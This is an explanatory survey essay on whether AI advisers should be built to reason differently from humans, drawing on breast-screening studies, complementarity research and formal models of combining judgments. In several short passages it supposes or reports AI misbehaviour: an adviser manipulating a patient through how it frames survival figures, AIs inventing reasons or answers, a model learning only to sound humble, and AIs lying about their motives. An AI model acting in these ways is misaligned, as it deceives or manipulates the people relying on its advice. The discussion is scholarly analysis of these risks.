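# Should AI advisers be built to reason unlike humans?

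## What it means for an AI adviser to reason unlike a human

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a recommendation, a forecast or an argument to a person who then makes the decision. One reason to want such an adviser is that it may be right where the person is wrong, which requires that it not make all the same mistakes. Some researchers therefore think advisers should be built to reason differently from people. Others want advisers that reason as their users do, because people can then understand and check them. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what "differently" means.

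A radiologist sees nothing to worry about on a mammogram, but detection software marks a spot on the same image and scores it 33 out of 100. The radiologist has to decide whether to call the patient back.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, counted how often radiologists and a commercial program disagreed on mammograms of women with cancer. They ran the program on mammograms of 454 women at Seoul National University Hospital who had survived cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other, then compared its results with what radiologists had reported at the time. The radiologists had caught 243 of the cancers, and the program caught 271. Both caught 205, the program alone caught 66, and the radiologists alone caught 38. Both missed the remaining 145, which were found by ultrasound or other means.

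The program could have helped the 66 women whose cancers it caught and the radiologists missed, but not the 145 whose cancers both missed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about 85 cancers. The program and the radiologists therefore tended to miss the same cancers, presumably because some tumours barely show on a mammogram. A program built to read mammograms less as radiologists do might have found more of those 145, or it might just have made more mistakes of its own.

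### Four things that can differ

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences between people and machine-learning models by stage of a decision: task definition, input, internal processing, and output. For an adviser, it helps to split internal processing into representation and inference, and to judge the output by its errors. An AI adviser can then differ from a human in four respects: the information it uses, the concepts it uses to represent that information, the procedure by which it draws inferences, and the errors that result.

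An AI adviser and a human can have different information. A doctor sees the patient in person, and much of what the doctor notices never reaches a model because it is hard to record as data. The Seoul program, for example, worked without earlier scans or clinical history. But a model may have learned from far more cases than one doctor sees in a career. Because their information differs, a doctor and a model can help each other even if they reason in exactly the same way.

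Concepts are the categories a person or an AI uses to sort information. Human languages differ in their categories; Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They separate this from a milder possibility, that a model produces ideas people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they hear them. The difference matters for advice because a person can weigh an unlikely idea on its merits, but has only the conclusion to go on when it rests on a distinction nobody can put into words. Pierucci and colleagues say it is still an open empirical question whether trained models contain such distinctions.

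Procedure means the steps an adviser takes to get from information to an answer. Language models pick up their own strategies during training, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these strategies "arrive inscrutable" to the developers. For example, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models use trigonometry to add numbers, which people don't do.

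Errors are the only one of the four that anyone can measure without looking inside the machine, and they directly determine whether advice can correct the person who receives it. van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 breast cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that human readers missed. The sample was small and selected for disagreement, but the difference in size is hard to attribute to chance.

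An AI can reach its answers by a very different procedure from a human's and still often make the same kinds of mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a test of 38 language models on 383 reasoning problems, built from a psychological theory that predicts which wrong conclusions people will draw. The higher a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between answers, the larger the share of its wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacies. The correlation was modest (0.36), and the ranking partly measures what people like, but the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models erred in less human ways. Models that learn from human writing can also learn the errors in it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where human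 and machine judgments may go wrong together because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

An AI trained on human concepts can also make mistakes that a human might not. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested a program in Strasbourg that had been trained on the standard categories radiologists use for lesions. Two radiologists reviewed its 304 false alarms. Most fell on something visible that might fool a person, such as calcium deposits or a patch of denser tissue, but in 23 of them the radiologists could see only normal breast tissue. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI generally to combine superhuman insight in a domain with errors in the same domain that few humans would make.

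*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) advises against the label "alien intelligence" until someone specifies what it implies, partly because two systems can behave identically while using very different procedures. The more useful term is "non-humanlike reasoning", which means reaching conclusions from information, concepts or procedures that people do not normally use. A system that reasons this way may still make the same errors as people, so researchers have to measure its errors separately.

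### Different reasoning, different values

An adviser can share a person's goals and still reason in an unfamiliar way, or it can reason like a person while serving someone else's goals, as a good salesman does. The case for non-humanlike advisers concerns only how they reason. Everyone in this debate wants a mammogram program to be designed to avoid missing cancers.

In practice, differences in inference are easy to confuse with differences in aim. Rastogi and colleagues discuss a hospital tool that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their need for care, and that contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. The fault lay in what the tool was built to predict, whatever the quality of its inferences. Cutoffs cause a subtler confusion. Jung and colleagues counted any score above 10 as a positive reading. A lower cutoff would catch more cancers but alarm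 more healthy women, so the right cutoff depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. A program with a low cutoff will disagree with a radiologist who dislikes needless biopsies, even if both read every image identically. Some apparent differences in perception may therefore come from weighing these two errors differently.

Authors also mean different things by "reasoning". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the decision an AI recommends from its reasoning, defined as the values the AI invokes to justify that decision. In this sense, an adviser can recommend what its user would have chosen but justify it with values the user rejects. The distinction is a good one, but a difference in values doesn't show whether the adviser would catch the user's mistakes.

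### What a person and an adviser can gain from each other

Researchers judge human-AI pairs by two standards. The stronger, complementarity, requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. The weaker requires only that the person do better with the AI's advice than without it, even if the pair does worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the first synergy and the second augmentation, and illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In sorting images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%, which meets the stronger standard. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, so the advice helped people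 a lot, but they would have done better to leave the task to the AI.

The hotel pattern is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI beat people without it by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the stronger party, a person who copies its every answer will do better than they would alone, but copying can't produce complementarity, because the pair does no better than the AI by itself.

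The oracle ceiling measures how much complementarity is possible between a person and an AI. It is the accuracy they would reach together if someone picked the right answer whenever either of them had it. If each gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the ceiling is 100 minus the number of questions both get wrong, which can't be determined from their scores alone.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Both wrong | Oracle ceiling |
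|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| They are independent | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 91 |
| They never overlap | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a person and an AI adviser each get 70 of the same 100 cases right. If they get the same cases wrong, the adviser can't correct any of the person's mistakes, however clever its procedure. If their errors are independent, the AI gets right about 21 of the 30 cases the person gets wrong. Error correlation, meaning how strongly the person's mistakes and the AI's go together across cases, determines where between 70 and 100 the ceiling on their combined score falls.

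But reaching the ceiling requires knowing whom to believe on each question. If the person has no idea and tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, the expected score is 70 in every row of the table. A person who sides with the right party in two out of three disagreements gets 77 when the errors are independent and 80 when they never overlap. A high ceiling shows that there is room for correction, but not that the adviser knows anything. If a coin replaced the AI, it would be right on about 15 of the 30 questions that the person gets wrong, which would raise the ceiling from 70 to 85 even though the coin's answers are random.

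Real data show the same pattern as the middle row, but more weakly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three people with an AI model on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception and unsafe actions. The committees scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored 78.0% (the oracle ceiling), compared with about 87% if their errors had been independent. The paper tested many automatic rules for making that choice, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even with the best-performing rule for each of 260 set-ups, the combined score averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

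The radiologist with the mark scored 33 is in the same position. A score of 33 is typical for a cancer that only the program caught in Seoul. But the program also marked 28 of 454 women without cancer, and radiologists had cleared 25 of those 28. Each year, 0.3 to 1% of breast cancer survivors develop a cancer in the other breast. If the Seoul proportions held at those rates, radiologists would disagree with roughly 40 to 125 false marks for every mark that showed a real cancer. Accepting all the marks they disagreed with would be a poor policy. Ignoring them would be too, because radiologists in Strasbourg who reviewed the program's marks dismissed 13 that were correct.

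In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that complementarity depends on one party's ability to identify and correct the other's errors case by case. They also allow for cases the ceiling leaves out, where both first answers are wrong but the final decision is right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two options, a team may settle on one that neither member first proposed. So the ceiling applies when a person chooses between two finished answers, but a person and an AI who exchange reasons could in principle exceed it.

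### Two design aims

Most work on making AI helpful trains models toward human judgment, meaning what people say, choose or approve of. The best-known method is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human preferences. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond matching answers and calls for accurate advisers that reason similarly to their users and report that reasoning faithfully, so that people are both willing and justified to rely on them. The rival aim is to build AI that differs from people. James Evans, quoted in UChicago News' *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, wants systems that make up for the limits of human understanding, whereas a more ordinary system would reflect what scientists were likely to think soon anyway. The two aims conflict on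 the questions that people get wrong. On those questions, training that rewards the answers people approve of may reward the model for sharing their mistakes, which would lower the oracle ceiling.

Training an adviser on human approval might preserve the useful differences in its reasoning, since people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* proposes combining models of human thinking with large data-driven ones, in the hope of keeping both human interpretability and machine precision. Some evidence suggests that useful differences will not arise on their own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of forecasting tests, current models lack the error pattern that complementarity requires. It also reports that prompting them to err differently did little, and that the remedy may have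 to come earlier in training. Difference can also reduce legibility, the ease with which a person can follow and check the reasons for an answer. If nobody can check an adviser's reasons, its user may be left guessing whether to follow its advice, even if its errors are independent of the user's own.

Three separate questions call for different evidence: whether an AI adviser that reasons unlike a human could help, whether anyone can build one, and whether people can benefit from its advice. Arguments of principle and formal models address the first, though a real radiologist, for example, may not satisfy a theorem's assumptions. Records of human and AI answers to the same questions show how much room there is for correction, and comparisons of models before and after training on human judgment show whether that training reduces it. To learn whether people can benefit, researchers have to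 give them advice and observe how they use it. There are also cases in science, board games and mathematics where people gained from adopting a machine's unfamiliar idea, which show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

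## Arguments of principle for and against building advisers to differ

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thinks researchers are building the wrong kind of AI for science. In a 2025 episode of *Big Brains*, a University of Chicago podcast, he called for "cognitive aliens", meaning systems with memory, reasoning and senses that people do not have. His argument starts from how scientists choose what to study:

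1. Scientists in a field converge on the same methods, data and problems.
2. Each method yields less over time, because people try it first where it is likeliest to work.
3. An AI that thinks like scientists, and learns from data they have already collected, will go where they have already gone.
4. An AI that avoids the crowd will therefore find more that is new.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) illustrates the first two premises with the history of AI. Early researchers worked with explicit rules and symbols, which suited the computers of the day and did well at chess and theorem proving. That success drew interest and money away from neural networks for decades, although the rules generalised poorly beyond such well-defined problems. Duede and Evans also cite a finding that when eminent life scientists died early, their long-time collaborators contributed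 less to the field, outsiders contributed more, and the outsiders' work was cited unusually often.

The evidence for the third premise is more awkward. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues searched 41.3 million natural-science papers and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They mapped papers so that similar topics lay close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than the others. The availability of data seemed to be a major cause, since scientists used AI most where data were plentiful.

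But much of this AI did not reason like a person. The most common methods included statistical tools such as support vector machines, which sort cases by drawing a boundary between them. If such tools are also associated with narrower science, humanlike reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Even an AI that reasoned nothing like a person would crowd into the same fields if it had to learn from the same data. So of the four ways an adviser can differ from a person, this evidence mainly favours giving it different information. Evans's own examples fit that reading. He pointed out on the podcast that engineers designed X-ray and MRI images for human eyes, removing detail that a machine might use, and that dogs can smell Parkinson's disease years before other tests detect it.

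The figures are also only correlations, and others look more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research that adopts AI tends to score higher on measures of novelty. Both findings can be true, since each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on fewer topics.

Duede and Evans distinguish two kinds of "alien" AI. A "cultural alien" proposes ideas that no current scientist is in a position to have but that scientists can understand. A "cognitive alien" makes predictions that no scientist could understand, for instance because they rest on a pattern in a thousand dimensions. The systems that Evans's group has built to propose what humans would miss are cultural aliens. Their successes support building more cultural aliens but are only weak evidence for building cognitive aliens, which Duede and Evans admit would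 be harder to communicate with.

An adviser built to differ from humans may propose ideas that nobody else thinks of because they are bad. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records this worry and Evans's reply that models tuned to avoid the crowd still produced promising hypotheses. Sourati and Evans (2022) describe such hypotheses for energy materials and medicines in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*.

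Duede and Evans raise a harder problem for their own side. A scientist can trust a result only by understanding the methods behind it or knowing the reputation of whoever produced it, and both depend on shared training, which also produces shared errors. An adviser built to reason differently faces the same problem, because the difference that makes it worth consulting also tends to make it hard to trust. Scientists can partly avoid this problem because they can test a hypothesis in a laboratory without trusting its source.

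### Strange intelligence

Evans wants engineers to make AI strange on purpose, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it will be strange whether or not anyone tries. AI has a different architecture from the brain, did not evolve, and has goals that its makers gave it, so they expect it to use different methods and fail in different places. In an earlier blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel draws on the philosophy of science to argue that the world is too complicated for any mind to handle without shortcuts, that there is rarely a single best shortcut, and that a machine with a different structure will take different ones.

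Both sides may be right about current AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity (acting as people do) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms). A language model can be inwardly strange but outwardly familiar if, for example, it adds numbers using trigonometry but falls for the same fallacies as its users. The premises about architecture support the claim that AI reasons by different procedures, but not the claim that it makes different errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes that developers have to design cognitive diversity deliberately.

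Users of a strange adviser also have to judge its mistakes differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare seemingly stupid errors, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence. They cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers that tiny changes to a picture could fool. The classifiers were responding consistently to features that people can't see. A radiologist might like an adviser that picks up such features, but would have no way of seeing when they had caused a mistake.

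Schwitzgebel's post suggests a use for strange AI reasoning that requires less trust. He and two colleagues had adapted the language model GPT-3 to the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts often could not tell its answers from Dennett's own. A better system might write philosophy that no person would write, some of it foolish and some of it brilliant. He compares this with AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016 partly through moves that experts thought bizarre. An AI philosopher would only have to be interesting, since human philosophers could study what it wrote and keep the ideas they found sound. But the comparison with Go makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because AlphaGo's wins showed that its odd moves worked, and philosophy has no comparable test.

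*Another Kind Of Diversity*, a 2015 Edge essay, argues for having both familiar and strange AIs. "Close AIs" would think more or less as people do and help them directly. "Far AIs" would educate themselves in places like the surface of the moon or the bottom of an ocean trench, and would think in ways people cannot fathom. People would learn by watching them. For example, if Far AIs arrived at the same mathematics as humans, that would be evidence that mathematical concepts are more than human inventions.

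The mathematics example works only if the AI developed its concepts alone, which rules out any model that learned from textbooks. A Far AI would also hardly be an adviser. It would be a source of evidence that people have to interpret for themselves, as an octopus is to a biologist. The essay therefore gives a reason to want AIs with different concepts, but no reason to follow their recommendations.

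*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) also argues for variety among AIs, because groups whose members work differently consider more hypotheses and keep exploring for longer. Its example of why continued exploration matters is peptic ulcers, which doctors long blamed on acid and stress until researchers showed that a bacterium caused most of them. But variety among AIs does not guarantee difference from people, since ten AI advisers could disagree with one another and still all miss what their user misses.

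### Human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that some tasks call for AIs that reason as people do. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The argument has four premises:

1. AIs will have to apply concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations unlike any that people have met.
2. Past judgments don't settle how to extend these concepts, and in ethics there may be no objectively correct way to do it.
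3. People still care how AIs do it, and the way they would endorse may depend on contingent features of human psychology.
4. AIs can't always ask. People may not understand the situation or have time to answer, or the wording of the question may decide the answer.

Carlsmith concludes that AIs must be both able and disposed to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. The ability will probably come as AIs grow more capable, so he is more concerned with the disposition.

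This is an argument for advisers that share people's concepts and their way of revising and extending them. It doesn't require an adviser to share people's errors. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks eating meat is fine and later decides that it is wrong. An adviser that reasoned as that person would on reflection could point this out sooner. The likeness doesn't have to be exact either. An AI's concept of honesty can differ slightly from people's if the AI behaves honestly in the cases that matter. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are wrong.

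Carlsmith's argument covers AIs that give advice as well as those that act on their own. Likeness to human reasoning seems to matter less in an adviser, except where manipulation is concerned, because a person makes the final decision and can reject an odd use of a concept. Suppose an adviser can predict that a patient will agree to surgery if told that 90 in 100 people survive it, and refuse if told that 10 in 100 die. Both statements are true, and the adviser has to choose its words. The patient never gets to judge whether that choice was manipulative. An adviser that didn't share the human concept of manipulation could therefore win the patient's agreement by means the patient would have objected to.

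One objection is that people differ in what they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the question of whose values an AI should serve, which the essay leaves open. A second objection is that good reasoners might all converge on the same philosophy, in which case a human style of reasoning would matter less. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives some grounds for hope, because philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly, and a machine can plausibly imitate whatever lets humans know philosophical truths. But a reader of the Forethought newsletter objects that the right ways to reason where people can verify answers may not be right where they can't. An AI could therefore become superb at mathematics without learning how to reason about ethics.

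### Metacognition and reasoning that people can check

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, would copy something narrower from people: metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. For many problems no method reliably gives the right answer, for example because the future is too uncertain or the values at stake can't be put on one scale. People get by with rules of thumb and stories, and wise people also know when to distrust them. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague after realising that the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are bad at metacognition and often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance. They think improving it would make AI more reliable, easier to understand and safer.

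Yet they doubt that a wise machine would think just like a wise human. Human metacognition is adapted to saving effort, and a machine with computing power to spare might sensibly work out what a person would guess. But computing costs money, and rules of thumb help machines as well as people when information is missing, so the two might come to reason alike. Either way, an adviser could reach its answers by a procedure unlike a human's and still detect when a question was beyond its competence.

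That knowledge would be useful even if the adviser still made the same errors. In the earlier example, a person and an AI each score 70 with independent errors, and the pair reaches 77 when the person sides with the right party in two out of three disagreements. If the adviser's warnings about its weak spots raised that share to five out of six, the pair would reach 84.

Such an adviser would be difficult to train. Johnson and colleagues suggest training models on what a wise human would do, or on whether their explanations are acceptable, but warn that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model trained this way might learn only to sound humble. The article also lists as an open question how people would know if a machine had become wiser than they are.

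A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, defines wisdom differently, as the ability to form good views by intuition. People can easily pass on an intuition but struggle to justify it. The first very capable AIs may have better intuitions than people but not be trustworthy enough to follow blindly. The post concludes that developers should prefer careful reasoning that people can check. It contrasts a "Peter Singer AI", after the philosopher who works out systematically what common moral intuitions imply, with a "Dalai Lama AI" full of insights that nobody can verify.

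This is an argument for legible reasoning, which need not resemble human reasoning. People don't normally think in long chains of numbered premises, and Singer is known for reaching conclusions that most people resist. Under the post's argument, an adviser could differ from its user in information, errors and even procedure, as long as the user could follow each step.

It also depends on AIs reporting their reasoning truthfully. People often invent reasons for an intuition afterwards, as the post admits, and Johnson and colleagues note that AIs can do the same. An invented argument can still be valid, but the user can't see what the adviser left out. Giving up intuition also has a drawback. In AlphaGo, the post's example, a network suggested promising moves without giving reasons, and a search explored where they led. The search needed those suggestions because Go has far too many possible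 games to explore them all.

### Joining human and machine models

Cleotilde Gonzalez and Tailia Malloy would rather combine humanlike and non-humanlike systems than choose between them. Their *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, which appeared in Current Directions in Psychological Science (2026), calls the models of human thinking cognitive AI and the data-driven ones machine AI, and proposes four ways to connect the two:

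- align the machine's internal representations with human ones;
- use machine AI to translate goals into a form that a cognitive model can work with;
- use cognitive models to guide and train machine AI with human-like data;
- let the two kinds of system adapt to each other over time.

Not all ways of making an adviser more humanlike would preserve its useful differences. Aligning its representations with people's would give it more humanlike concepts, which should make its advice easier to follow. Training it on human-like data could also pass on the human errors it is there to correct.

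*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* objects to an earlier proposal by Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari. It argues that if human thinking is noisy and biased, an AI partner should compensate for those faults rather than reproduce them. The article adds that AI trained on records of human behaviour already picks up humanlike patterns without help from cognitive theory. It proposes judging designs by how well the human and the AI perform together.

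The objection works against an adviser that answers questions by imitating a person, but it has less force when the imitation is used to predict the person. A model that reproduced a radiologist's oversights could identify the images the radiologist was likely to misread, and a second program that read images differently could then examine those. Evans likewise said on the podcast that his group needed a model of how actual scientists behave before it could build an alien. A good model of human reasoning may therefore be one component of a non-humanlike adviser.

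### Ethics and questions with checkable answers

A roughly right way to settle the dispute would be to use advisers that reason unlike humans where people can check the results, and humanlike ones in ethics. But this conflates whether a question has an answer that doesn't depend on what people think with whether anyone can find out the answer in time.

| Question for the adviser | Does the answer depend on what people think? | When can someone check it? |
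|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | No | Before relying on it |
| Will this material turn heat into electricity? | No | After a laboratory test |
| Does this mammogram show cancer? | No | Often only after the decision |
| How will a new technology change society in 50 years? | No | Too late to be of use |
| Is this way of persuading someone manipulative? | Disputed | There is no outside check |

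Unusual reasoning in an AI adviser does the least harm when its ideas are tested before anyone acts on them. Suppose an AI proposes 100 materials and 95 are useless. A laboratory that tests them all will find the five good ones without having to understand how the AI came up with them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each test costs. When several AI systems disagree, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends identifying the assumptions behind the disagreement and choosing an experiment that can distinguish between them.

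A radiologist has to decide before learning the truth, so can judge the adviser only by how it did in earlier cases. Long-range forecasts lack even that record, though Carlsmith suggests grading an AI on shorter-range ones. Doing so is riskier if the adviser reasons unlike humans. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that AI abilities aren't correlated the way human abilities are, then skill at predicting next year is poor evidence of skill at predicting the next 50 years.

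Ethics has no agreed record to consult. Experiments can show whether people tell good advice from bad, but only on questions the experimenters can answer. That strengthens the case for advisers that reason like humans, because users can judge moral advice by little except whether it rests on the kind of reasoning they would endorse. Yet people can share moral blind spots as well as factual ones. An adviser built in 1700 to reason as its owners did might have found little wrong with slavery. Johnson and colleagues ask why anyone should assume that today's values are the right ones, and warn that aligning AI to them could stall moral progress.

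How much a moral adviser that reasons unlike humans could offer depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, the adviser might be right where everyone else is wrong, but people would have trouble telling its insights from its errors. If there are none, its verdicts have no authority over people unless those people would accept them on reflection. In both cases, it could raise a consideration that people had overlooked and put it in terms they could weigh, much as Schwitzgebel hopes an AI philosopher would. That gives people a reason to listen to the adviser, but not a reason to adopt a verdict that nobody can assess.

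Carlsmith proposes postponing some of the hardest cases. Developers would first build AIs for tasks that don't require them to reason much like humans, then use those AIs to work out how to handle the tasks that do. Decisions about settling space, for example, might wait. Manipulation is more urgent, because the AIs doing the preliminary work would already be talking to people and might be able to manipulate them.

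## Mathematical models of combining two judgments

How much is it worth to have an adviser whose errors differ from one's own, and how much accuracy should anyone give up to get it? Part of the answer is arithmetic. In the simplest case, a person and an AI each estimate a number and somebody combines the two estimates. The best-known result is the diversity prediction theorem, made popular by the social scientist Scott Page, who also worked with Lu Hong on a separate model of how diverse groups search for solutions. It holds for groups of any size:

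squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose the true value is 100, a person says 90 and an AI says 112. Their average is 101, so its squared error is 1. The squared errors of the two estimates are 100 and 144, which average 122. Each estimate is 11 away from 101, so the spread is 121. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 122 − 121 = 1, the squared error of the average.

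Now suppose the AI says 130. The spread more than triples, to 400, but only because the AI is more wrong, which also raises the average squared error to 500. The average of the two estimates is 110, with a squared error of 500 − 400 = 100, so it is no closer to the truth than the person's estimate alone.

| Person says | AI says | Average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
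|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 89 | 122 | 1 | 121 |
| 90 | 112 | 101 | 122 | 121 | 1 |
| 90 | 130 | 110 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

If the true value is 100, an AI estimate of 88 is as accurate as one of 112, but averaging it with the person's estimate achieves almost nothing because both are too low. A spread between the two estimates helps when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth.

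The theorem is pure algebra, so no data could refute it. Each estimate's error is the error of the average plus the estimate's difference from the average. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the differences add up to zero. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives the theorem from Pythagoras's theorem and disputes a common reading of it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore had written that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error as much as one more unit of ability. But diversity and ability both depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other, as in the third row of the table. Landemore's claim holds when diversity rises while ability stays fixed, as it does between the first two rows.

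*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the theorem guarantees only that the squared error of the average is never greater than the average squared error of the individuals. Averaging therefore does at least as well, in squared error, as picking a member of the group at random, but it may do much worse than the best member. If the person had said 99 and the AI 130, the average would have been 114.5, and the person would have been far better off ignoring the AI.

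Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether groups with more widely spread guesses are more accurate. They asked students at the University of São Paulo to guess how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had. They drew thousands of random groups from the guesses and compared each group's spread with its error. The correlation was close to zero at every group size for the candies and ranged from −0.11 to 0.28 for the paper strip, so groups with more spread didn't have clearly smaller errors. The same 139 students guessed both the strip and the book. Their average was 1.8% too low for the strip but 28.4% too low for the book, presumably because most of them underestimated the number of pages, and averaging can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

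### Choosing the weights

The diversity prediction theorem describes a set of answers once the truth is known. Anyone deciding beforehand how far to trust an AI has to go by its track record. Suppose that the errors of the human and the AI each average out to zero over many cases, so that neither is biased. Let sH and sA be the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations), and let r be the error correlation. The best weighted average then gives the human a weight of

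(sA² − r·sH·sA) / (sH² + sA² − 2·r·sH·sA)

and gives the AI the rest. The average squared error of the combined estimate is

sH²·sA²·(1 − r²) / (sH² + sA² − 2·r·sH·sA)

Take a human whose typical error is 10 and an AI whose typical error is 5.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the human | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 27% | 3.57 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 20% | 4.47 | 5.59 |
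| 0.4 | 6% | 4.97 | 6.42 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 6.61 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, a human with twice the AI's error can still reduce the combined error from 5 to 4.47. This gain almost disappears at a correlation of 0.4 and is gone at 0.5. In general, the less accurate party adds something only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which here is 5/10. As the AI becomes more accurate relative to the human, a lower correlation is therefore enough to make the human's estimate worthless.

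The last column shows the error from weighting the two judgments equally. With uncorrelated errors it is 5.59, which is worse than the AI alone. For these two parties, equal weighting beats the AI only if the correlation is below −0.25. So even when two judgments together contain useful information, combining them badly can give a worse result than using the better one alone.

When the correlation is above 0.5, the formula gives the human's estimate a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8, the best rule is to start from the AI's estimate and move away from the human's by a third of the gap between them, which brings the error back to 4.47. This works because the human tends to err in the same direction as the AI, but by more, so the human's estimate helps show whether the AI's is too high or too low. But the method is safe only for someone who knows the correlation well, and it would be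 odd to ask a doctor to use it. If the weights must be between 0 and 1, the rule about the ratio still holds.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) represents a set of predictions geometrically, as one point in a space with a dimension for each case. The human's predictions, the AI's predictions, and the true values are each a point in this space. Every weighted average of the human's and the AI's predictions lies on the line segment between their two points, and the best average is the point on that segment closest to the true values.

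The example above then becomes a triangle. The sides that meet at the truth have lengths 10 and 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is the error correlation. Uncorrelated errors make a right angle, and the shortest distance from that corner to the opposite side is 4.47. The angle narrows as the correlation rises, reaching 60 degrees at a correlation of 0.5. The closest point on the opposite side is then the AI's corner, so giving the human's estimate any weight moves the combined estimate away from the truth.

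Ferrario proves that a weighted average of a human's and an AI's predictions beats both only if the human's disagreements with the AI point against the AI's errors and are large enough. Even then, averaging removes only the part of the AI's error that lies along the direction in which the two disagree. To illustrate, Ferrario trained a model to predict Californian house prices and invented human predictions at various angles and distances from the model's. When the human predictions differed from the model's in the same direction as its errors, or at right angles to them, the best weight for the human was zero. When they differed in a helpful direction but not by very much, it was best to follow the human entirely.

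With more than two parties, the order in which they confer also changes how much weight each estimate gets. If an expert and an assistant average their estimates, and then average the result with the AI's estimate, the AI's estimate gets half the total weight. If the assistant and the AI confer first and the expert joins last, the AI's estimate gets only a quarter. Ferrario shows that adjusting the weights at each step can cancel this effect, but a hospital would first have to notice that the order of its consultations was affecting the weights.

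### The price of difference

A developer may have to make an AI less accurate to make its errors less like people's. The formula shows when that is worth doing. In the example, a correlation of 0.4 gives a combined error of 4.97. If the developer removes the correlation, the AI's own error can rise from 5 to about 5.7 before the combined error exceeds 4.97.

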